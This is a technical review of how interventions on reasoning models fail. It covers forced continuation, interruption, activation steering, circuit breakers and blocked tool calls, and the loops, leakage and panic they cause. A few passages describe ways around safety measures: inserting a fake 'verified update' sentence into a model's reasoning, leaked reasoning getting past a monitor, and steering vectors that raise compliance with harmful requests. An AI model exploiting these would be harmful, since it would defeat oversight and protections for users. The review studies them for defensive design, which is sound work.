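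More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested forced continuation on three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Whenever a model finished early, the software cut the response at the first sign of a final answer, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to 20 times. On the 2024 AIME problems, as the number of continuations rose, the smallest model's average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and its accuracy fell steadily. The table gives accuracy without and with forcing. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

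| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% | 33.9% → 33.4% | 19.2% → 17.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% | 50.7% → 47.8% | 37.9% → 36.6% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.8% | 51.5% → 51.9% |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on every test, while the largest gained slightly on three of the four. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit models of this kind, but the largest model's results don't really support that conclusion.

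A geometry problem whose correct answer is 113 illustrates the damage. The smallest model reached 113 in 9,287 tokens and confirmed it after each of the first two continuations. After the third, it reopened steps it had already settled, found a conflict between two calculations and changed its answer to 15, but it did not enter a repetition loop.

### Deleting earlier reasoning

Aghajohari and colleagues also tried interrupting the reasoning and deleting most of it. In their main setup, the software stops the model after 8,000 tokens and builds a new context from the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. It then recalculates the key-value cache and lets the model continue, repeating the cut every 4,000 tokens after that. Even without training for this, the smallest model scored 37.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 29.3% for ordinary reasoning. Longer reasoning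 may account for part of the gain, since each method had its own rule for using extra tokens.

A model can therefore continue sensibly after losing much of its earlier text, at least when the cut leaves a few thousand tokens of recent work. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per stage and half of that carried over, the models almost never finished within the token budget. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model that sees so little of its own work keeps going when it should conclude. They don't report whether the unfinished responses were loops or new attempts.

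### Forced endings

Budget forcing can also cut reasoning short. When the reasoning reaches a limit, the software inserts the closing marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

Capping the length of a model's reasoning can rescue a response that would otherwise never end. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a cap of about 30,000 tokens slightly improved their model's scores, because the model could make a best guess when it was stuck in an infinite loop. The net gain was two more correct answers out of 500 on MATH500, two out of 198 on GPQA Diamond and none on AIME. A cap is an easy way to stop a loop from using up the whole response, but most of the text it cuts off is probably ordinary long reasoning.

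*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes software that can end a model's reasoning less abruptly. When the model has used about 95% of its budget, the software raises the logits of a line break and the closing marker, which gives the model some chance to stop at a natural point. It forces the marker only if the model reaches the limit.

Closing the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model stops reasoning. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. They let it reason in steps of 256 tokens, with "Wait" inserted between steps, and then gave it 512 tokens for the answer. In one case, the model gave the correct answer, 18, and then produced conflicting reasoning about how many eggs would be left on the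 third day until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

They compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on 525 long reasoning examples and a third version that also went through reinforcement learning, with penalties for wrong, unfinished and unnecessarily long responses. The next table shows the share of incomplete steps.

| Version | 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps | No step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
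| Original | 20.1% | 18.1% | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning | 75.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 0.9% |

The measure counts a step as incomplete if the inserted "Wait" cut it off before the model gave an answer, so many of these failures come directly from the 256-token limit. But the same limit affected the three versions very differently, so a designer can't choose a reasoning budget without testing it on the particular model.

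Tarunokusumo and Cunha also give a clear example of a verbatim loop, in which a model repeatedly writes the subtraction 1685.05859 − 16384. They count all such responses as incomplete, so at most 1.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses can have looped to the end when it ran without step limits. With forcing, the incomplete responses are too numerous and varied to give a useful upper bound, so the experiment can't show whether forcing caused more loops.

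### Hard stops at different points

The most detailed experiments on interruption come from Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They let each model solve a problem without interruption and recorded the length of its reasoning. They then cut that reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted text and let the model continue. The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on mathematics and programming problems.

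Wu and colleagues tested hard stops, in which the software closes the reasoning immediately, with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Accuracy generally rose the later the stop came, as one would expect if the unfinished reasoning contained useful work. It made no real difference whether the stop came mid-sentence or at the end of a paragraph, so waiting for the end of a sentence or paragraph may do little to protect the answer.

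When their reasoning was stopped early on hard problems, the models often continued it in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the reasoning moved into code comments. One response restated nearly the same test for an important road in a network more than a dozen times, with remarks such as "So I'm stuck again", before completing the program. This resembles a semantic loop, although it ended without intervention.

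Forcing the model to begin its answer in a fixed format shortened the leaked reasoning on mathematics problems but lowered accuracy. In one case, Qwen3-1.7B still reasoned in its visible answer. It immediately gave 12 as the answer to an age puzzle, then added a step-by-step explanation that reached the correct answer, 24.

Leakage matters for safety because a system might close a model's reasoning when a monitor flags it. If the model then resumes the same reasoning in its answer, the intervention has moved the harmful text to where the user can read it. Wu and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but a designer could check for this by running the monitor on the answer as well.

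### Requests to speed up

In a second experiment, the software left the reasoning open and inserted a message in the model's own voice saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less afterward, while Magistral's output length changed little. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the new errors to what they call panic, in which the model drops its reasoning almost at once. (The paper's text puts the share at up to 80%, and a caption puts it at over 90%.) They count a response as panic if the model closes its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. These are the rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

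| Point of interruption | AIME 2024 and 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The rates barely changed when the researchers moved the threshold to 0.5% or 2%, and the label agreed with human judgment in 45 of 50 cases. Some of the late cases could be normal endings, because a model interrupted 90% of the way through may have been about to finish.

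Panic rates varied widely among the other models. Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of AIME responses when interrupted at the 30% point. The rate rose to 13.1% when the model was prompted to reason in very short notes. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% compared with 30.7%).

In one example, GPT-OSS-20B had to find the chance that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the grand prize. It had already worked out that 115 draws win a prize and only one of them wins the grand prize, which makes the chance 1 in 115. After it was asked to hurry, it ended its reasoning and repeated the correct counts, but wrongly simplified the final fraction to 1 in 105. This kind of panic is close to the opposite of a loop, since the text ends too soon. A safety message that adds urgency could cause similar errors in an answer that reads well.

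### New information midway

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues changed details of each problem and then inserted a correction partway through the model's reasoning. The model had to use the correction to solve the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late.

In one common failure, called self-doubt, the model questioned the correction and continued with the old version of the problem. In one programming task, the correction changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model noticed the conflict but kept returning to the original wording. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after interruptions at the 30% point. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B showed very little of it. GPT-5 did the labelling and agreed with human judgment in 88% of 50 cases.

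A short addition to the inserted text stated, again in the model's voice, that the model had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, although Qwen3-8B still struggled with programming. A paraphrase worked about as well. Putting the correction in a new user message, outside the reasoning, worked better than inserting the correction alone but slightly less well than inserting it with the added statement.

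The guided correction usually used fewer tokens in total than starting again. But the statement about verification is a risk for a safety system. The model had verified nothing, and an attacker who can insert text into the reasoning could use the same sentence to make a false instruction more convincing.

Wu and colleagues didn't count loops in any of these experiments, but they cite research by Fan and colleagues in which questions with a missing premise made reasoning models write two to four times as much, often while returning to the same doubts. A safety system that removes information the model needs might have a similar effect, but this is a guess based on a different setup.

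### Suppressing words such as "wait"

If inserting "Wait" can prolong reasoning, banning the word might shorten it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) lowered the logits of "wait", "hmm", "however", "but" and several similar words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Responses to MATH500 problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy hardly changed at any difficulty level.

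This is good evidence that a model can lose some of its usual connecting words and still reason, and it counts against the idea that any token ban is likely to break the text. But it comes from one small model on one kind of task. The share of failures due to excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%, so if the number of wrong answers stayed about the same, other kinds of error must have become more common.

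Ding and colleagues also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. This resembles self-reinforcement from a single copy, but a very small probability can still be small after a hundredfold increase. Their other figures are weaker evidence. Wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as correct ones, but hard problems could cause both the extra words and the errors.

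Developers can also discourage words such as "wait" during training. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that was meant to answer directly but had begun to include reasoning marked by such words in its answers. A training penalty reduced these words from 7.3 to 0.6 per mathematics response. Their rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the responses also shrank to roughly a third of their length. The model therefore seems to have dropped much of the extra reasoning as well as the words that marked it.

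### Larger and newer models

Increasing model size reduces some of these failures, but not all. Larger Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models leaked less reasoning into their answers. Inserted corrections reduced Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on easy problems by up to 75%, while larger Qwen3 models handled them well. However, the larger GPT-OSS model showed more panic.

The training method may matter as much. Muennighoff and colleagues asked whether forced continuation would work better on models trained with reinforcement learning. The later test by Aghajohari and colleagues doesn't answer that question, because the three models it used learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning.

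These experiments also didn't interrupt the hidden reasoning of the leading commercial models. Outsiders can't edit that reasoning through the public interfaces, so for now only the companies that run the models can do this test. Wu and colleagues instead turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write its working in the answer. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so they advise against treating the result as a test of its real reasoning.

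## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the calculation that produces the next word but not the existing text. A safety system can use it to make a trained model more honest or less toxic without retraining. The system needs a steering vector, a list of numbers that describes how to change the model's activations at a chosen layer.

A developer builds the vector by running two contrasting sets of examples through the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with safe and malicious coding prompts. The vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

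v = average for safe examples − average for malicious examples

When the model responds to a new prompt, the software replaces its activations h at that layer with

h + αv

The steering strength α controls the size of the change, and a negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues named a widely used version of the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They average the differences between paired examples and, at every position after the user's prompt, add this average to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

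A value of α means little outside its own experiment, because activations differ in size between models. To make a model write fearfully, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used a strength of 30 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) therefore also reports the size of each change as a fraction of the original activations, which is easier to compare.

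### How strength changes the next word

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze α in a simplified model that turns each context directly into activations and then into logits. Each token has a log-odds score M, which is high if the token is more likely after the positive examples than after the negative ones. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, a token i with an original probability p_i has this probability after steering:

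p_i × exp(α × M_i) / Σ_j p_j × exp(α × M_j)

Suppose a system steers toward caution, the text so far is "The path is", and only three words can follow. The scores and starting probabilities in this example are invented.

| α | "clear" (M = 0) | "icy" (M = 1) | "dangerous" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

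As steering gets stronger, the probability of "icy", a word that suits a cautious answer, rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern a bump and prove that most tokens follow it. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the probability-weighted average score. Stronger steering raises that average until only the highest-scoring tokens still gain. Moderate steering therefore favors a range of suitable words, which shrinks to very few at high strength.

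At a strength of 4, "dangerous" has more than 90% of the probability, so top-p sampling at 0.9 discards the other two words. Chen and Wang described the same loss of alternatives in repetition loops, but here it happens before the model has repeated anything.

In a real transformer, very strong steering also keeps the prompt from affecting the output. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before it uses them, so when αv is much larger than h, h contributes almost nothing to the rescaled result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector. If the software steers every position this strongly, the model produces the same logits at every step, and greedy decoding repeats one token forever, even if the model does no copying.

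Tests on eleven models, from a small GPT to modern models, matched the main predictions. At a steering strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous" with a vector for evil, and "happiness" and "ecstatic" with a vector for joy. The share of responses that expressed the concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve. But in some settings, the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated.

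Steering also made every tested model worse at predicting ordinary web text. When the steering strength α is small, the increase in loss grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples it. At high strengths the loss levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This is partly true by construction, since a well-trained model predicts ordinary text best when unaltered. A reader may not notice the effect of a small α.

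The theory explains how a model's vocabulary narrows, but it can't explain self-reinforcement. In the simplified model, the next word depends on the general concept in the context and not on the exact words, so the model can't copy a sentence.

### Copying after a disturbance

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied copying by measuring the activation of neurons, the small units that make up the feed-forward network that each layer contains alongside its attention heads. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four open models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons whose activation increased most "repetition neurons".

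To test whether these neurons cause repetition, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 non-repetitive texts for each model and generated them again with greedy decoding. From the 51st token onward, they added 1.0 to the activation of the selected neurons. The more neurons they changed this way, the more texts became repetitive.

In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its sentence, then returned to an earlier one, "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean", and kept repeating it along with the sentence about sink drains. Without the intervention, the model went on to explain what a sink drain is. The copied sentence was harmless. Because it first appeared before the intervention, a loop detector that examines only the text written afterward would miss the first copy and could react later than necessary.

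As a control, Hiraoka and Inui raised the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This also made many texts repetitive, though fewer than raising the repetition neurons' activations did. They suggest that unstable internal states contribute to repetition. The control matters more for safety systems than the main result does, because nobody designs a steering vector to activate repetition neurons, but a change unrelated to repetition can still start it.

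The experiment doesn't show how much can be added safely, because the researchers only tried adding 1.0. Greedy decoding also makes repetition more likely, but the models were writing normally until the intervention, so the loops had not already started.

Switching off the repetition neurons after a text had begun to repeat reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Most of the loops therefore didn't depend on these neurons alone. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) proposes a different internal change to prevent degenerate text.

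### How damage grows with strength

*Genesis Steering* (2026) measured degeneration at six steering strengths in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The steering vector made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of a safety system's purpose, but the results show how quickly text can break down. Each row covers 100 requests. Without steering, the model complied with 11%.

| Strength | Requests complied with | Degenerate responses |
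|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 31% | 5% |
| 6 | 60% | 15% |
| 8 | 79% | 44% |
| 10 | 74% | 82% |
| 12 | 52% | 100% |

The paper rules out any steering strength at which more than 10% of responses degenerate. The highest compliance rate in the table under this rule is 31%, although the vector reached 79% at a higher strength. At a strength of 12, every response was degenerate, but the judge still counted about half as complying. A test of whether steering achieved its goal can therefore give broken text a good score.

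Weak steering seems much safer. *Where to Steer* (2026) used a multiplier of 1 on tests of truthfulness and safety and had GPT-5.5 rate the responses for repetition on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The average ratings were all about 4.9 or higher, but a few responses could still have looped. If a looping response scored 1 and all others scored 5, an average of 4.89 would mean almost 3% of responses looped.

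In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), subtracting a refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a strength of 0.5 changed the model's behavior while keeping its text coherent, but strengths of 2 and above made the text repetitive. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) similarly found that high strengths consistently led to repetition and invented facts when they steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Prompting alone preserved the summaries' quality but gave weaker control, and combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. A developer who adds an instruction to the prompt may therefore be able to use a weaker vector.

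Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The developer first finds the highest strength that doesn't make the text clearly degenerate, for instance by concentrating most of the probability on a few tokens. Up to that limit, the developer then picks the strength that best produces the desired behavior without lowering quality by more than a set amount. The best strength varies with the prompt, so a limit based on short, easy prompts could be too high for others.

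### Two types of collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* distinguishes two ways steered text fails: repetition collapse, in which the model repeats itself, and truncation collapse, in which the response is cut short. The experiments covered seven behaviors relevant to alignment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Collapse could begin abruptly, and the risk depended on the steering strength (α), the behavior, and whether steering increased or decreased that behavior. A single limit on α is therefore not enough, even for one model.

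*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that failures depend on which behavior is steered and in which direction. It compared 288 sets of matched responses, generated with positive, negative and no steering. Twelve sets contained a response that had not ended even at the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering reduced refusal and five when it increased hallucination (the invention of facts).

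Unending responses are a serious failure even when they are not loops. The researchers removed these sets before a judge scored the rest, so the behavior scores leave out the worst cases. Steering toward refusal caused no unending responses, but it failed to raise the average refusal score, which was 2.51 with steering and 2.62 without.

Strengthening a trait may damage text more than weakening it. *Steering at the Source* tested this with six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in two open models. Steering in either direction reduced coherence, but when it strengthened the persona, coherence collapsed more steeply and at lower steering strengths. The paper attributes this difference to the model being pushed toward text it would rarely write. The unending responses are consistent with that explanation, since a model trained as a helpful assistant rarely drops its refusals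 or invents facts on purpose.

That would favor safety systems, which usually try to weaken a harmful trait, but weakening a trait too much also reduced coherence. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, barely reflected this loss, changing by at most 0.5% for all personas except hallucination.

The choice of layer also matters. Srivastav steered the language of the output, for example from English to Chinese, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. Language is easy to measure, though it is not a safety property. In all 20 series of tests, each covering every layer, strong steering in the late layers led to some kind of failure, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the model. Steering these layers also sharply increased repetition, and in 19 of the 20 series it narrowed the range of tokens in the text.

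One reason may be that changing a late layer leaves few layers after it to adapt. Eshraghi and colleagues steer a middle layer so that the remaining layers can combine the change with everything else before the model chooses a token. But the safest layer varies between models. Srivastav also limited responses to 40 tokens, which is enough to detect a rapid collapse but not to measure how long a loop lasts.

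The best layer and strength also depend on the direction of the language switch. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs steered from Chinese to English switched to the target language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered from English to Chinese. These figures cover every layer and strength tested, including many that developers would not choose.

Srivastav also had Qwen 3.5-2B answer 200 school science questions while steering it toward Chinese. At a moderate strength, it reasoned in Chinese in 98% of its responses and answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, down from 92% without steering. Most of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. At a high strength, every response was in Chinese, so it would have scored higher on language alone, but none contained a valid answer.

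Random sampling does not reliably prevent such damage. *Steering at the Source* sampled its responses at a temperature of 1, and coherence still collapsed. In the invented example about the path, at a steering strength of 6, raising the temperature to 2 would lower the probability of "dangerous" only from 99% to 89%.

### Steering only some tokens

*COLD-Steer* (2026) changes the model's activations only while it processes the prompt, so that small errors in the vector don't add up. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and still changed the model's behavior.

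Eshraghi and colleagues tried a simpler method in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. At each token, the software steers with a fixed probability. They tested this on two tasks, making toxic text less toxic and neutral text more fearful. The table shows how much the average scores from automatic classifiers changed for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
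|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 70% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 30% of the tokens reduced toxicity almost three-quarters as much as steering 90% did, but increased fear only about a fifth as much. Partial steering may work better for suppressing a behavior than for adding one, although two tasks are too few to establish a rule.

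Steering only the first 32 tokens of a response showed the same contrast. The software did this in 90% of the responses, which affected about 27% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by 0.230, nearly as much as when the software steered half the tokens at random, while fear rose by only 0.070.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, tests whether a system can better choose which tokens to steer. It compares several selection rules while keeping the vector and strength fixed. One rule, CFP, measures how well the model's current activations match the target behavior and steers where the match is worst.

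Another rule, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It calculates the gap e between the desired match and the current one, and a running average ē of the gap over roughly the last five tokens. The probability of steering the next token is

base rate + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A passage that stays off target therefore attracts more steering than a single stray word. The developer sets the base rate so that the system steers the intended share of tokens overall.

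The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B toward fear while it answered 200 general instructions, and measured rep-3, the share of repeated three-word sequences. Rep-3 rose from 0.01 without steering to 0.12 when they steered every token. The next table shows the results when they steered fewer tokens.

| Rule for choosing tokens | 20% steered | 50% steered | 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
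| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| CFP | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CLABS | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Steering a random fifth of the tokens removed most of the extra repetition, but also most of the control. In the earlier paper, the same model's fear score rose by only 0.012 with 10% of the tokens steered and by 0.055 with 30%. Choosing the tokens well recovers some of that control. With the smallest shares of tokens, CFP and CLABS changed the model's behavior two to three times as much as random steering did.

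The results suggest that CLABS offers a good compromise between emotional effect and repetition when it steers half the tokens. It achieved 89–92% of the emotional effect of full steering, and its repetition score (rep-3) was 0.02 instead of 0.12. However, the researchers did not measure both in the same test. They scored emotion on continuations of short texts and repetition on answers to instructions, with different response lengths and temperatures.

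Two outputs for the opening "Let's be friends!!" differed in quality. The fully steered model wrote about ghosts and ended with "The dark of death and dying alone!" When CLABS steered half the tokens, the model wrote a fluent sentence about being afraid of public speaking.

Even gentle steering toward fear made the answers slightly worse. Two judge models preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one about 49% of the time when CLABS steered a fifth of the tokens, and about 39% of the time with full steering. When the goal was to reduce toxicity, both judges preferred the answers steered by CFP and CLABS at every level of steering.

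All the runs also used three safeguards against damaged text. The software kept the activations at their original size, limited how far they could move along the steering direction, and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. When Eshraghi and colleagues turned all three off in a test of toxicity reduction, repetition roughly tripled and perplexity rose from about 30 to 82. They did not test the safeguards separately, so the repetition penalty alone could account for much of the difference. Steering without these safeguards may cause far more repetition than the table shows.

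A developer who steers fewer tokens may also want to steer each one more strongly, because the best strength in these experiments increased as the share of steered tokens fell. But stronger steering narrows the choice of words at each steered token, and the repetition figures for partial steering come from tests at a fixed strength.

The researchers also prove that the feedback in CLABS settles down instead of swinging ever more widely, provided that the model responds linearly to steering. The proof covers how closely the activations match the target, but it doesn't rule out repetition. A model that wrote the same frightened sentence forever would match the target perfectly, so the system would still need a separate loop detector.

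### Steering to a target value

Adding a fixed vector to the activations also changes tokens that are already acceptable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests two ways to avoid this. Both measure how far the activations lie along the steering direction and leave them alone if they are on the acceptable side of a boundary. Otherwise, one method moves them to a fixed target value. The other reflects them across the boundary, so a small deviation gets a small correction.

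In this invented example, the boundary is at 0 and the target is 2. The fixed method adds 2 to every token.

| Starting value | Fixed addition | Move to target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fixed addition pushes the last token from an acceptable value to 3.5, which may be beyond anything the model normally produces. Activation capping is similar to the two selective methods because it acts only when activations leave a normal range.

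Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then used steering to counteract them. In single responses, all three steering methods worked about equally well. With the best settings, honesty scores were between 62 and 77 out of 100, and coherence scores were between 87 and 89. The researchers chose settings that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence, so these results do not show how each method performs at other strengths.

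In longer conversations, with 5 turns in the honesty test and 10 in the compassion test, fixed addition caused a lot of repetition, both within a response and from one turn to the next. The two selective methods caused substantially less and still maintained the desired behavior. A test of single responses would not have shown this difference. The coherence score may not reflect it either, because it rates fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written sentence can score highly every time the model repeats it.

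Herbster and colleagues measure repetition between turns by counting four-word sequences that recur and sentences that closely resemble an earlier one in meaning. Both measures tend to rise as a conversation grows, so the researchers compare the results with those from unsteered conversations of the same kind.

The selective methods also did less harm to general abilities, although moving activations to a target still reduced those abilities when the researchers steered Llama toward honesty. Both methods depend on a well-placed boundary. If it is too strict, the system will correct many harmless tokens and behave more like fixed addition.

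A system can also limit steering to a small part of the model. *Steering at the Source* proposes that steering the residual stream damages text because the stream mixes the relevant trait with unrelated information. The researchers therefore looked for the attention heads that contributed most to a persona. In each of the two models, three heads in a single layer stood out. Steering only these heads still changed the persona, and it reduced coherence much less than steering the residual stream did.

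This evidence concerns personas and style, and the heads may not control other safety-related behavior. The main measure was coherence rather than how often the model looped. The method is compatible with steering fewer tokens, so a developer could test the two together.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, deliberately disrupt harmful text, whereas gentler steering methods try to keep the response usable. Developers fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful responses no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. If the model later begins a harmful answer, its altered activations lead to the incoherent text that Sel and colleagues reported.

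A developer can add a probe that detects the disrupted activations and stops the output. Without one, the model may continue writing nonsense until it ends the response or reaches the length limit.

Incoherent text after a harmful request is therefore a sign that the circuit breaker worked, but after a harmless request it means the circuit breaker was triggered by mistake and ruined a good answer. Weak steering applied by mistake might leave such an answer almost unchanged. Evaluators should report degeneration rates separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a single rate would count successes as failures.

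Circuit breakers are also less flexible than steering. Herbster and colleagues point out that circuit breakers require developers to retrain the model before the threat arises. Operators can add a steering vector to a finished model, then change its strength or remove it while the model is in use.

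## Blocking an agent's tool calls

When a safety system blocks a tool call, the model usually keeps working from whatever the harness writes into the context. Most harnesses add the model's exact call, followed by a notice that it did not run, and then ask the model to continue. They handle ordinary failures, such as a misspelled argument, the same way, with the error message in place of the notice.

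The notice that a call was blocked should make the model less likely to try it again. But the call is also in the context now, where induction heads can copy it.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which of these effects is stronger. For a call a that will fail, let C be the context before the attempt and C_fail the context after the harness has added the call and its error message. The corrective gain is

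G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C_fail)

where P is the probability that the model writes exactly that call. A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the call less likely, as the harness's designers intend. A negative gain means that it made the call more likely.

To find out why the gain is positive or negative, Gumaan used another context, C_neutral, which contains the call and a notice that says nothing about success or failure, such as "Call recorded." This splits the change into two parts:

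copying part = log P(a | C_neutral) − log P(a | C)

meaning part = log P(a | C_fail) − log P(a | C_neutral)

The copying part is the effect of having the call in the context at all, and the meaning part is the effect the error message adds. The two sum to −G. If a model responded appropriately to the error, the meaning part would be strongly negative.

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each failing call differed from a correct call by one change, such as a missing argument or a wrong tool name, so the mistakes came from the same set for every model.

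The gain was negative in all six models and averaged −17.4 in natural-log units, or about −1.03 per token. The record of the failure therefore made each token in the failed call about 2.8 times as likely, and a whole call typically about 35 million times as likely. The whole call's starting probability was tiny, because any exact string of that length is improbable.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and the failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call token for token in 19% of cases after the attempt, compared with 0% before it. Almost all of these exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 27% to 43%, compared with 0% to 3% for the other three models.

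Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The meaning of the error messages also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because the messages named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs. There, the meaning of the error output made a repeat slightly less likely, but copying far outweighed this effect.

Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because it shares most of its wording with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3, while the failed call's rose by about 13 more than that.

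The probability that a model repeated a failed call depended more on the number of copies of that call than on the explanation in the error message. Adding the tool's full signature and a hint about the right argument had no measurable effect. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message raised the log-probability of a repeat by a further 0.7, and a second identical failure raised it by 3.3.

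### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. In the table, a repeated failure is a failed call that exactly matches an earlier failed call in the same task. A task counts as ending in a loop if the model repeats an action and uses all its steps.

| What the harness does | Failed calls that are repeats | Tasks ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
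|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but bans the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describes the failure and bans the call | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

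With so few tasks, the lower repeat rates from the instruction and from the description alone could be due to chance. The effects of the ban and of deletion are clearer.

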